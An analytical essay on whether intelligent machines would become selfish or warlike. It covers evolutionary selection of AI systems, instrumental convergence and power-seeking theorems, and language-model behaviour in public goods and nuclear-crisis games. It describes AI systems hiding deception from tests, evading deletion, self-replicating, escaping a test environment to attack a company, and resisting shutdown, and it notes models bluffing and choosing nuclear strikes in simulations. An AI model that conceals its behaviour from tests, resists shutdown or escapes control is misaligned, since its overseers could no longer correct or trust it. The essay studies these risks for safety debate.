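Models can progress unevenly even across subjects where answers can be checked. Yang's models were trained mostly on mathematics. Five of the original models got 85 to 91 per cent of their finished solutions right on a standard set of mathematics problems, but only 21 to 56 per cent on his main set of physics problems, which also had definite answers. In physics, one has to decide which principle applies and which effects to ignore before starting the algebra, and careful algebra cannot correct a wrong decision. *Primitives and Paths* describes similar results within mathematics, where reinforcement learning mostly made models more reliable at carrying out solutions they already knew,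 while weak planning limited them on unfamiliar problems.

Reinforcement learning may also leave a model's ability in untrained subjects unchanged. The model that Zhai and colleagues trained to search documents solved 84 of 100 mathematics problems both before and after the training. People's abilities are uneven too, but we expect someone who excels in one subject to be at least competent in related ones, and that expectation may be wrong for machines.

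### Longer tasks

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a measure called the time horizon, which covers a wider range of work than games and mathematics problems. A system's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. METR's estimates rise from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview three years later.

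These figures show no plateau, but they also have no point marked "human level" where one could appear, because a person who needs 16 hours for a task is just working at the normal speed.

Ord argues that the time horizon behaves somewhat like the average time between mistakes. If a system has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of work, halving that chance doubles its horizon. Going from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours would then require making fatal mistakes about 270 times less often, but the system would not have to learn to do any step it couldn't do before.

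Longer tasks usually also contain harder steps, so much of the real improvement is probably in something other than reliability. Still, a rising time horizon is mainly evidence of reliability on the kind of task METR uses, which Ord describes as routine professional work on a computer.

METR also can't reliably estimate horizons beyond about 16 hours, because its longest tasks take a person about that long. Its present test couldn't show whether progress had stopped there or become twice as fast.

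### What a test cannot show

Any test marked out of 100 can also run out of harder questions, and then it can't measure further progress. Yang added a set of recent contest problems to his study partly because scores on the standard set were already close to the maximum.

Test scores can also stop rising at the human level because people wrote the answers. If a photograph of a husky is labelled "wolf", a machine that correctly answers "husky" loses a mark. On such a test, a machine that surpassed the people who wrote the answers would score slightly lower than one that copied them. Chess ratings avoid both problems, because they have no maximum and depend only on who wins.

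The evidence from games is much clearer than the evidence from other work, partly because a program can tell who won. Researchers can use the results both to rate a machine and to train it, so games are easy for machines to learn as well as easy to measure. The tasks with the best records are therefore the ones where we would most expect machines to surpass us, and success at them is weaker evidence about work that is hard to score.

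The lack of clear scores also weakens the sceptics' argument. If a machine gave better advice than any human lawyer on whether to settle a case out of court, people might take years to find out, because nobody learns what the other choice would have led to.

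## Whether selfishness and warlikeness come from natural selection

In his 2012 commentary on Chalmers, the philosopher Jesse Prinz raised the possibility that even if machines could surpass us, we might destroy ourselves before building them. Intelligence enables a species to make weapons, which get more powerful as the species learns more, and eventually a war may end its civilisation.

Chalmers can accept this without giving up his argument, because such a war would be a defeater. How long the building takes also matters. If a species with nuclear weapons has a 1 per cent chance of destroying itself each year, it has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, but less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 500.

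Machines would face the same danger only if aggression comes with intelligence and not from our ancestry. We can't settle this by looking at humans, because we are both highly intelligent and the product of natural selection. Ants fight wars between nests, though their brains are far smaller than ours, so war doesn't require much intelligence. It is harder to test whether high intelligence leads to war, because every highly intelligent animal is also a product of natural selection.

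### Why natural selection favours selfishness

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that intelligence and the drive to dominate have separate origins. Natural selection gave animals the drives to survive and dominate. Machines have not gone through it, so there is no reason to expect the same drives in them, however intelligent they become. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, explain that on this view, people who expect machines to want power are mistaking them for living things. *Instrumental succession* draws a similar contrast between the evolutionary history of humans and the engineered history of AI.

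Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher who also commented on Chalmers, suggested that an AI without our biological heritage might lack even our sense of self. Such a machine could hardly be selfish in the ordinary sense, though it might still do a lot of damage while carrying out a task.

Zador and LeCun's argument depends on how selection produces selfishness. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that are together sufficient for natural selection:

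1. Individuals differ from one another.
2. Some of these differences affect how well they survive and reproduce.
3. Offspring tend to inherit the differences.

Suppose one bird in a hundred takes more than its share of food and raises three chicks for every two that other birds raise. If the chicks take after their parents, greedy birds will be the majority after twelve generations, even if no bird wants descendants or knows that it is competing.

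Selection does not favour fighting without limit, though. Suppose two birds meet over food that is worth two extra chicks, and losing a fight means eight fewer chicks. A fighter among birds that always give way gains two every time. But if every bird fights, each wins half the time and loses half the time, for an average loss of three, so a bird that gives way does better because it loses nothing. If two birds that give way share the food when they meet, selection leads to a stable mixture in which one bird in four is a fighter.

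Selection can also favour helping others. The biologist William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives spreads when *rb* > *c*. Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the recipient inherited the same gene from a shared ancestor. Suppose a squirrel that gives an alarm call loses 0.2 offspring on average, because the call attracts a hawk, and its neighbour gains 0.6. If the neighbour is a full sibling, *r* is 1/2 and *rb* is 0.3, which is more than 0.2, so calling spreads. If the neighbour is a cousin, *r* is 1/8 and *rb* falls to 0.075, so selection favours keeping quiet.

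Hamilton's rule helps explain why animals can be unselfish towards relatives and merciless towards outsiders. A worker ant usually has no offspring of her own but is closely related to her nestmates, so a gene that makes her die fighting a rival nest can still spread. If natural selection ever acted on computer programs, exact copies of a program would have a relatedness of 1 to each other and 0 to us. They might therefore behave more like an ants' nest than like individuals in conflict with each other.

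### Competition between companies

Lewontin's conditions don't require genes or living tissue. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI development will meet all three, in which case machines will go through natural selection. There are many different AI systems. Some do better than others in the market, and developers copy features of the successful ones into the next generation.

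Hendrycks expects natural selection to favour selfish machines. He thinks companies and governments will adopt whichever AI agents are most effective against their rivals, and that those agents "will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints." He expects anyone who keeps a human in charge of every decision to lose to a competitor who doesn't. AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures*, a textbook page, also predicts that AI systems will be selfish by default.

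Suppose one sales program in a thousand misleads customers, and companies make two copies of it for every copy of an honest program because it brings in more money. After ten rounds of copying, about half of all sales programs will be misleading, even if no company meant to deceive anybody.

Boudry and Friederich report that Hendrycks also considered whether selection might make machines kind to us. Kinship won't make them kind, since we are not related to them. The other possibility is reciprocity, or exchanging favours. If a machine loses 1 unit by doing a favour and gains 3 when the favour is returned, helping benefits it on average as long as the chance of a return is more than one in three. But if machines become so capable that they gain only 0.5 from our favours, helping us will leave them worse off even if we always return the favour.

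In the sales example, though, the program that misleads customers makes money for its owner, so the selfishness may be entirely the owner's. Boudry and Friederich would call an AI selfish if its own continued existence was one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers wanted. A program can spread through the market without that goal. They give the example of cocker spaniels, whose genes have spread because people find floppy ears cute. Saying that the genes are manipulating us adds nothing to this explanation.

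### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, puppies inherit the differences, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Hendrycks assumes that AI will undergo selection of some kind, but his conclusion requires *blind* selection. This distinction matters little in biology, since the mechanism is the same either way, but it is crucial for predicting character.

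A process can also be more or less Darwinian. Boudry and Friederich take this idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who compares evolving populations along several dimensions. They argue that AI development differs from typical natural selection on at least three of these dimensions.

| | Typical natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Where new variants come from | Random changes, mostly small | Engineers' changes, some of them large, along with trial and error |
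| Where features come from | One or two parents | Any earlier system whose design engineers can copy, including a competitor's |
| Who chooses which variants to copy | Nobody | Developers, influenced by customers and regulators |

Boudry and Friederich consider the choice of variants the most important. Even if all the changes were random, an intelligent selector could decide which ones to keep. In the sales example, suppose developers test every program before copying it and delete 90 per cent of the misleading ones. The ratio of misleading to honest programs is then multiplied by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 in each round, and the misleading ones soon disappear. If the tests catch only 40 per cent, the ratio is multiplied by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and misleading programs still spread. Testing has to catch more than half of them to outweigh the advantage deception gives in the market.

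Breeding doesn't guarantee safety, because the result depends on what the breeder wants. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich would call such systems domesticated, since people would still control which ones to copy. But their aggression would come from what people selected for, as it does in a fierce guard dog, so it wouldn't show that intelligence leads to aggression.

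Hendrycks could answer that competition leaves developers little choice about what to select for. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has sometimes made technology safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and security failures exposed after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power, which critics expected to become more dangerous as companies cut costs, is now one of the safest energy sources per unit produced.

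These examples are encouraging, but they work partly because accidents are hard to hide. People hear about plane crashes, while a program that misleads its users might go unnoticed for years. Boudry and Friederich admit that engineers understand modern AI less well than they understand aircraft. They compare AI developers to plant breeders before modern genetics, who sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident but still decided which potatoes to plant.

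An intelligent machine might also work out what its developers are looking for and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich object that a machine would do this for selfish reasons only if it was already selfish, so the pretence cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair answer to the claim that selection *creates* selfishness. It is less reassuring if selfishness can arise in another way, for example because staying switched on helps a machine finish its task, or because the machine learned from human writing.

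### When nobody controls the copying

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that blind selection could make AI systems selfish and hard to switch off if they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power and money. They compare this to domestic animals going feral when people stop controlling their breeding. They also quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagines a walled park where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners use it to make more robots like themselves.

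If humans lost control of intelligent machines, blind selection would not always follow. A machine might design its own successors, choosing their features with more foresight than any dog breeder. Boudry and Friederich think that superintelligent machines would have little reason to rely on a process as clumsy as natural selection. But this removes only one cause of selfishness. The machine would choose successors by its own standards, and whether those suited us would depend on its original goals.

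### Breeding for intelligence

*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, takes a gloomier view of breeding. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standards and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domestication and going feral.

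Their main objection is that AI developers are breeding for a dangerous trait. Farmers bred cows for milk and maize for size, and neither trait helps a cow or a maize plant escape the farm. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, the trait that lets people control other animals. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, this selection will make machines better at deceiving people and more likely to escape control. The NESS (2026), a blog post on the paper, adds that nobody has ever bred an animal to be more intelligent than humans.

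Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that greater ability does not bring a desire to escape. For decades, developers have selected chess programs for ability, and the programs now beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control. He thinks a desire to dominate has to come from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess programs are a weak test because they can only choose chess moves. A program that could write software and rent computers would have many more ways to escape. But Boudry is right that the ability to escape is not a reason to escape. Both sides can be right. Breeding for intelligence may never make a machine want to escape, but if a machine came to want that for some other reason, its intelligence would make it harder to stop.

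#### Many breeders

Boudry also answers the complaint that he and Friederich assume central control. Anyone can copy and modify an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Müller and colleagues say this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology." A company may select a model for docility. A social media platform may then select versions that hold people's attention, and a criminal may select versions that evade filters.

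Boudry replies that selection by many breeders is still breeding, even without a central plan. Thousands of medieval farmers, each with their own preferences, produced the old varieties of crops and dogs this way. Different preferences should also pull AI in different directions, which makes it less likely that every system will end up selfish. When a criminal selects a harmful program, the harm comes from the criminal's intentions.

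His reply works best for people who know what they are selecting for. But people also select without meaning to, as Darwin noted in describing the "unconscious" selection of farm animals. Suppose users spend slightly more time with chatbots that flatter them, and companies keep whichever versions people use most. Flattery will spread even though nobody asked for it, and people may not like the chatbots they end up with. Human preferences still determine which chatbots are kept, so a chatbot gains nothing by looking after itself unless users happen to like that too.

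#### Rare failures

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that developers can judge a complex system only by its outward behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a program fails disastrously once in a million tasks. Ten thousand tests have only a 1 per cent chance of revealing the problem. If customers give the program a million tasks a day, it will fail about once a day.

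In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that animal breeders also had only outward behaviour to go on, since for thousands of years nobody knew anything about genes. This is true, but misjudging a program is riskier than misjudging a puppy, because the developer may have sold a million copies of the program, while the breeder has only one dangerous dog.

#### Imperfect control

Müller and colleagues' strongest point is about attempts to stop programs that are already evolving. Any imperfect method of deleting self-copying programs will favour those that are best at avoiding deletion, just as antibiotics kill most bacteria but leave a few resistant ones to multiply.

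In the sales example, developers delete 90 per cent of the misleading programs in each round, so these programs are dying out. Now suppose that one program in a million misleads customers but behaves well during tests, so that developers catch only 30 per cent of this kind. Relative to honest programs, the number of these programs is multiplied by 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 in each round. After 41 rounds, they make up about half of all programs, while the misleading programs that tests easily catch have almost disappeared.

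This could happen even though developers do all the copying, so breeding can favour concealment if the breeders have a bad test. Developers could prevent it by improving the test during those 41 rounds. Boudry and Friederich say that natural selection would produce deceptive machines in this way only if deception built up over many generations without developers responding effectively, and that nobody has given a convincing reason to expect that. Boudry adds that AI companies do respond, by retraining models that behave deceptively.

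If programs did go feral, Boudry expects an arms race without a final winner. Some computer viruses already change their own code to avoid detection, and decades of fighting between viruses and antivirus software have not led to a real catastrophe. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts either. He admits that our ancestors drove several species of large animals to extinction, but says that was a contest between one clever species and several stupid ones. Feral programs, he argues, would face tame programs of similar ability, though this assumes that the tame programs keep up.

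### Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Both kinds of selection already exist inside computers. The best-known example of blind selection is Tierra, a program the biologist Tom Ray wrote in 1990. adaptivesoftware's *The artificial life lesson* traces the idea to a conversation more than ten years earlier, when Ray was a graduate student working on rainforest vines. In a Harvard cafeteria, a stranger from MIT's AI laboratory mentioned to him that a computer program could copy itself, and Ray immediately thought of adding mutation.

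Tierra is a simulated computer in which short programs copy themselves, sometimes with errors, and compete for memory and processing time. Ray made its rules, but he did not give the programs a task or score them. A program spread if it left more copies than its rivals.

The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes how parasitic programs evolved that lacked the instructions for copying and used those of their neighbours. The neighbours evolved resistance, and then other programs evolved that exploited the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, and then cheats began to take advantage of them.

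None of these programs was intelligent in any ordinary sense. The rabies virus, another example from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, has no brain, yet it changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects. These examples are good evidence that blind selection can produce exploitation without intelligence, but they don't rule out that an intelligent system could become exploitative in some other way.

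The Darwin Gödel Machine is a recent system for improving AI agents that write software. It keeps an archive of agents, picks one, and uses a language model to write a modified version. It tests the new version and adds it to the archive if it works well enough. Because the agents modify their own code, an agent that gets better at programming may also get better at improving itself.

Müller and colleagues think that systems like this are moving closer to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry disagrees because people chose the tests. These include SWE-bench, in which an agent must fix errors in real software, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises. An agent has descendants mainly if it does well on these tests, and it cannot get more by stealing memory from other agents, as a parasite in Tierra could.

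Boudry seems right about who does the selecting, but the variation differs from Tierra's. Mutations in Tierra are random, while a language model that rewrites an agent can aim for an improvement. If people ever stopped choosing the tests, such a system could evolve much faster than Tierra. A test can also reward something its designers did not intend, such as an agent passing without fixing the error.

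In Avida, a later system, programs copy themselves as Tierra's do, but each has its own protected memory, and the researchers reward programs for solving logic problems. Conflict also appeared in Avida, in experiments where parasites and hosts evolved together. So exploitation can evolve even when researchers set some of the standards for success, if programs can also gain by exploiting one another.

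### Which conditions hold now

AI systems already meet Lewontin's conditions in the weak sense that dogs do. There are many models, some are more successful than others, and new models inherit features from old ones. A new model can also inherit what an earlier model learned, which animals cannot do through their genes. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls this Lamarckian evolution, after the biologist who thought animals pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives.

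Blind selection also requires that no one choose which variants to copy, and there is little sign of such unguided copying outside experiments. Companies decide which models to train, release and withdraw. According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues acknowledged in their April paper that no known agent could fully replicate itself, that people still maintained the machines, and that open-ended self-improvement happened only in closed test environments.

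In their July reply, Müller and colleagues stress how quickly this could change. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which language models broke into computers and installed copies of themselves. They say this is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but think it could allow a move to the ecosystem scenario.

That same month, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reader who commented on Boudry's essay regarded this as effectively self-preservation and replication. The agents did escape human control for a time, which weakens any argument that assumes people will always keep it. But for natural selection to occur, the agents would also have had to produce altered copies of themselves, and the more successful alterations would have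 had to spread over many generations. The attack lasted a few days and gives no evidence of that.

#### Signs of a change

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, say that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to use in regulation until someone can measure it. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would cover the whole system around a model, not only whether the model itself is capable, biased or deceptive.

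One useful measurement would be the average number of working copies an escaped program makes before somebody deletes it. At an average of 0.9, a thousand escaped programs would dwindle to about five after 50 generations, while at 1.1 they would grow to about 117,000. If the average stayed above one without anybody's help, people would have lost control of the copying.

That alone would not show natural selection, because the copies might all be identical, as they are with most computer viruses. Investigators would also need to find inherited differences between the copies, and evidence that some versions were becoming more common because they were better at copying themselves or avoiding deletion. Suppose that 5 per cent of escaped programs disguise their files in January and 60 per cent do so in June. Selection could have caused the increase, or a criminal might have released a new version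 in March. Tracing the programs' ancestry could distinguish the two. Under selection, the programs that disguise their files in June would descend from those that did so in January, and would have multiplied faster than the rest.

Feral programs would probably not be selfish at first. Another of Boudry's readers points out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. A program that companies had selected for helpfulness might similarly stay helpful for some time after escaping.

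How long this would last depends on how many generations selection needs. Boudry writes of thousands of generations of blind selection in one essay and millions in the other. For animals, either figure would mean a very long time, but a program that copied itself once an hour would go through a thousand generations in six weeks and a million in 114 years. If programs could also pass on what they had learned and design their own improvements, as Müller and colleagues expect, they might need far fewer generations than animals do.

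## Whether such traits can arise without natural selection

A machine could behave selfishly without generations of selection. It might protect itself because it can't finish its task if somebody switches it off, or it might have learned selfish behaviour from human writing.

### Staying on to finish a task

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008, and Bostrom in 2012, that many of the same things would be useful to machines with very different goals. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, and he lists survival, keeping its present goals, improved thinking, better technology and more resources as things a machine would find useful. He combines it with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a machine of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Even a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of π could calculate more of them if it had more computers, and it couldn't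 calculate any while it was switched off.

*Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, gives the example of a robot that has to cross a street to fetch coffee. The robot has no fear of death, but it doesn't walk in front of a truck, because a smashed robot can't fetch coffee. In the same way, a machine could gather resources without greed.

Everyone wants the robot to avoid the truck, but some people don't want it to stop its owner from switching it off. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee, and there is a 10 per cent chance that its owner will switch it off on the way. Disabling the switch raises its expected reward from 0.9 to 1. But the robot does better to leave the switch alone if disabling it takes so long that the coffee goes cold and the reward falls to 0.8, or if it loses 5 for disobeying its owner.

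A thing can be useful for a goal without being worth pursuing. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accuses Bostrom of inferring too quickly that what is useful is also worth pursuing. Thorstad would find more money useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Predictions of catastrophe need a third and much stronger claim, that machines would pursue power even if doing so would permanently disempower humanity.

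Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A country may want power without wanting to destroy all the others, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

### Random rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) stated part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They had critics such as Zador and LeCun in mind, and asked whether a tendency to seek power would appear even in a model with no instincts.

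In their model, a machine moves between a limited number of states, each of which gives a reward, and it always follows the best plan for collecting rewards. Suppose it can either shut down or settle permanently into one of *n* other outcomes. The rewards for all *n* + 1 outcomes are drawn at random from the same range, and only the reward of the final outcome counts. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best in only one of *n* + 1 cases. That is 25 per cent of cases with three other outcomes and 1 per cent with 99.

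The rewards needn't come from separate random draws. Suppose making tea pays 9, making coffee 5, making soup 2 and shutting down 1. These four rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and shutting down gets the highest reward in only six of them. Turner and colleagues prove a weaker statement for much more complicated environments. Among all the ways of shuffling the rewards, avoiding shutdown is best at least as often as shutting down, provided the machine cares about its average reward over a very long time.

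They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts can kill the player. If random rewards replaced the usual score, a perfect player would still usually avoid the ghosts, because a living player can reach thousands of outcomes, while a dead one is stuck on the "game over" screen.

#### What "power" means in the theorems

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In symbols, the power of a state *s* is

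((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and *V*(*s*) is the most reward the machine can collect from *s* onwards. The discount rate *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The average is over all the reward schemes the machine might have.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A machine that has shut down collects the same reward *r* at every step, for a total of *r* + *γr* + *γ*²*r* + … = *r*/(1 − *γ*). Subtracting the first *r* and multiplying by (1 − *γ*)/*γ* leaves *r*, which is ½ on average. A machine that can remain in the better of two states, its current one or another, gets the larger of two random rewards, which averages ⅔. With nine states to choose from, the average is 0.9.

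Power in this sense means having good options, and the formula does not refer to control over people. As Thorstad points out, a machine whose goal was to save whales would seek this kind of power too. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the best plans also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They admit they do not formally understand when power-seeking would disempower anyone else.

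### Whether the theorems apply to trained machines

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, and that even superhuman systems rarely follow the best possible plan. Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) addresses the second problem by showing that many other ways of making decisions also produce a tendency to seek power. The first problem, that AI systems aren't given random rewards, is harder to remove.

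Thorstad gives the example of a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he came close to becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would create more ways to shuffle his values that would make him a criminal, without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

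Training can change the odds in the same way. If a machine has 99 alternatives to shutdown, random rewards favour shutdown 1 per cent of the time. But if its developers have trained it thoroughly to shut down on request, it may do so 99 per cent of the time, almost regardless of the number of alternatives.

Thorstad also questions the counting of states. Imagine that engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the machine does nothing but count sheep. It can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If there are 900 dream states and 100 others, and rewards are assigned at random, the best state will be in Dreamland 90 per cent of the time. If the number of states predicted behaviour, engineers could keep most machines harmless by offering them Dreamland. It seems far more plausible that an intelligent machine would see that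 counting 400 sheep is much the same as counting 500, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what a machine will do.

A defender of the theorems could reply that real-world outcomes differ in ways that matter to a machine's goals, while the dreams do not. That is reasonable, but it requires knowing something about the goals, and the theorems were meant to apply without that knowledge.

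#### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and still finds much less convergence than Bostrom does. Given any two acts in a one-off decision, such an agent is as likely to prefer one as the other.

A machine with random desires is more likely to choose an act that leaves more choices open. Suppose a game offers a different prize on each of ten days and ends as soon as the machine takes one. The first day's prize is the machine's favourite only one time in ten, so it waits nine times out of ten. This agrees with Turner and colleagues' result.

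But a bias towards keeping choices open can favour risking death. Gallow imagines a machine that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so the bias favours it.

Gallow finds two other biases, one towards acts with more predictable results and one towards keeping one's present desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the second, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. Gallow adds that a bias can make an act more likely without making it likely. For example, people asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

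#### Goals learned in training

Training may not give a machine the goal its developers intended. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), in 2023 Krakovna and Kramár extended the theorems to goals that a machine learns. They argued that if several goals fit the training equally well, a machine that has learned one of them is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. For example, if nobody switched off the coffee robot during training, its experience fits "fetch coffee" as well as "fetch coffee unless someone tells you to stop".

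Developers could fix this gap by switching the robot off during training and rewarding it for not resisting, but they would still have to foresee the other situations in which the two goals lead to different behavior.

Turner himself has warned against applying the theorems too readily to trained systems, because a trained system may not try to maximise its reward, just as a pianist whose teacher rewarded her with sweets may come to love music more than sweets. *The Veto Variable* therefore treats it as an open question whether today's most advanced systems regard shutdown as undesirable.

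Small systems sometimes learn goals their designers didn't intend. Thorstad mentions one that was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests. He thinks language models are less prone to such mistakes because they understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, it refused and gave moral reasons.

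His example is more reassuring about a model's understanding than about its behaviour. Many people can explain why cheating is wrong and still cheat in an exam. A better test would be to give a model a task and the means to cheat, then observe what it does.

#### Chess programs and off switches

Boudry objects in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* that machines need not have the kind of goal that makes survival useful. HAL, the computer in the film *2001*, kills members of its crew when they plan to disconnect it. A chess program never resists being unplugged just before checkmate, even though this stops it from winning, because its goal applies only within a game. Boudry recommends giving every AI goals of this kind, which it would pursue only while running and which would always be subject to further instructions.

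A chess program has instrumental goals on the board. It protects its queen because a queen helps it win, even though the rules don't reward keeping one. It can choose only chess moves, so it doesn't try to stop anyone from unplugging it.

*If Anyone Builds It* uses chess to make the opposite point, that a program can beat its opponent without feeling competitive. The two uses are compatible, because a machine can act against someone's interests without human feelings, but whether it does depends on its goals and the actions available to it.

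Boudry's advice is sensible, and it shows that instrumental convergence is not a law of nature. The advice works only if developers can reliably give a machine the goals they choose. They can write such a rule directly into a chess program, but they have to train it into a language model.

### Learning from human writing

People have written a great deal about lying, revenge and war, as well as kindness. A language model learns to predict this writing, so it may reproduce our conflicts without having evolved. Boudry accepts this. He doubts that current models really want anything, but isn't surprised that they can imitate human lying and manipulation. A model can pick up a habit this way even if the habit doesn't help it achieve a goal.

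#### Games about sharing

In a public goods game, players decide how much to give to a common fund that benefits everyone. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven copies of a language model play 15 rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to give. The experimenters multiplied the total contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the players.

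If all seven give everything, each gets back 32 tokens. But each token a player gives returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to that player. A purely selfish player would therefore give nothing and share in what the others gave.

Each round, players could also choose between a group with rewards and punishments and a group without them. In the first group, a player could spend one token to add one token to another player's total or take away three. The instructions did not tell the models what to aim for.

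| Player | Average gift out of 20 tokens |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 |
| Humans in an earlier experiment | 18.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 |

The five reasoning models in the lowest rows each gave less than every ordinary model. But more reasoning didn't always reduce giving, since o3-mini gave more at high reasoning effort than at low. It also earned less at high effort, perhaps because its players punished one another more. The models, all from 2024 or early 2025, differed in many ways besides reasoning, so the table can't show that reasoning caused the difference in giving.

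Varying the amount of reasoning within one model is a better test. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) did this with GPT-4o in a one-round, four-player game. The model cooperated in 96 of 100 trials when it answered immediately, but in only 33 of 100 when it first reasoned through 15 steps. Most of the drop appeared by five or six steps.

This may be evidence that thinking makes a model selfish, but a model that thinks may instead recognise the game and give the textbook answer, as a student would in an exam. Economics textbooks say that a self-interested player of this game should give nothing. The tokens are also worthless to the model, so keeping them brings it no advantage outside the game.

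Models with broadly similar abilities can also behave very differently. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Payne and Alloui-Cros had models play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it ruined them. This difference probably has more to do with how the companies trained their models than with how intelligent the models are.

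#### Simulated nuclear crises

In Payne's 2026 study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played games as leaders of rival countries with nuclear weapons. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the other's choice. The signal and the action could differ, so a model could promise restraint while preparing an attack. The options ranged from total surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described in words, not ranked by number. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was informed of the change.

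The models bluffed without being instructed to. One wrote in its reasoning that its opponent "may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit". Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to give in. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but occurred, and Payne found that a taboo against nuclear weapons did not restrain the models. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw.

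A deadline made a large difference. Claude won all six of its games against other models without a deadline, but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and six of eight with one. It often seemed passive in open-ended games, but would use nuclear weapons when it was about to run out of time and lose. With so few games the exact win rates are unreliable, but the reversal is hard to explain if each model has a fixed level of aggression.

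No people played in the study, so it doesn't show that the models were more warlike than people. Payne cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices also depended heavily on how the experimenters described the crisis.

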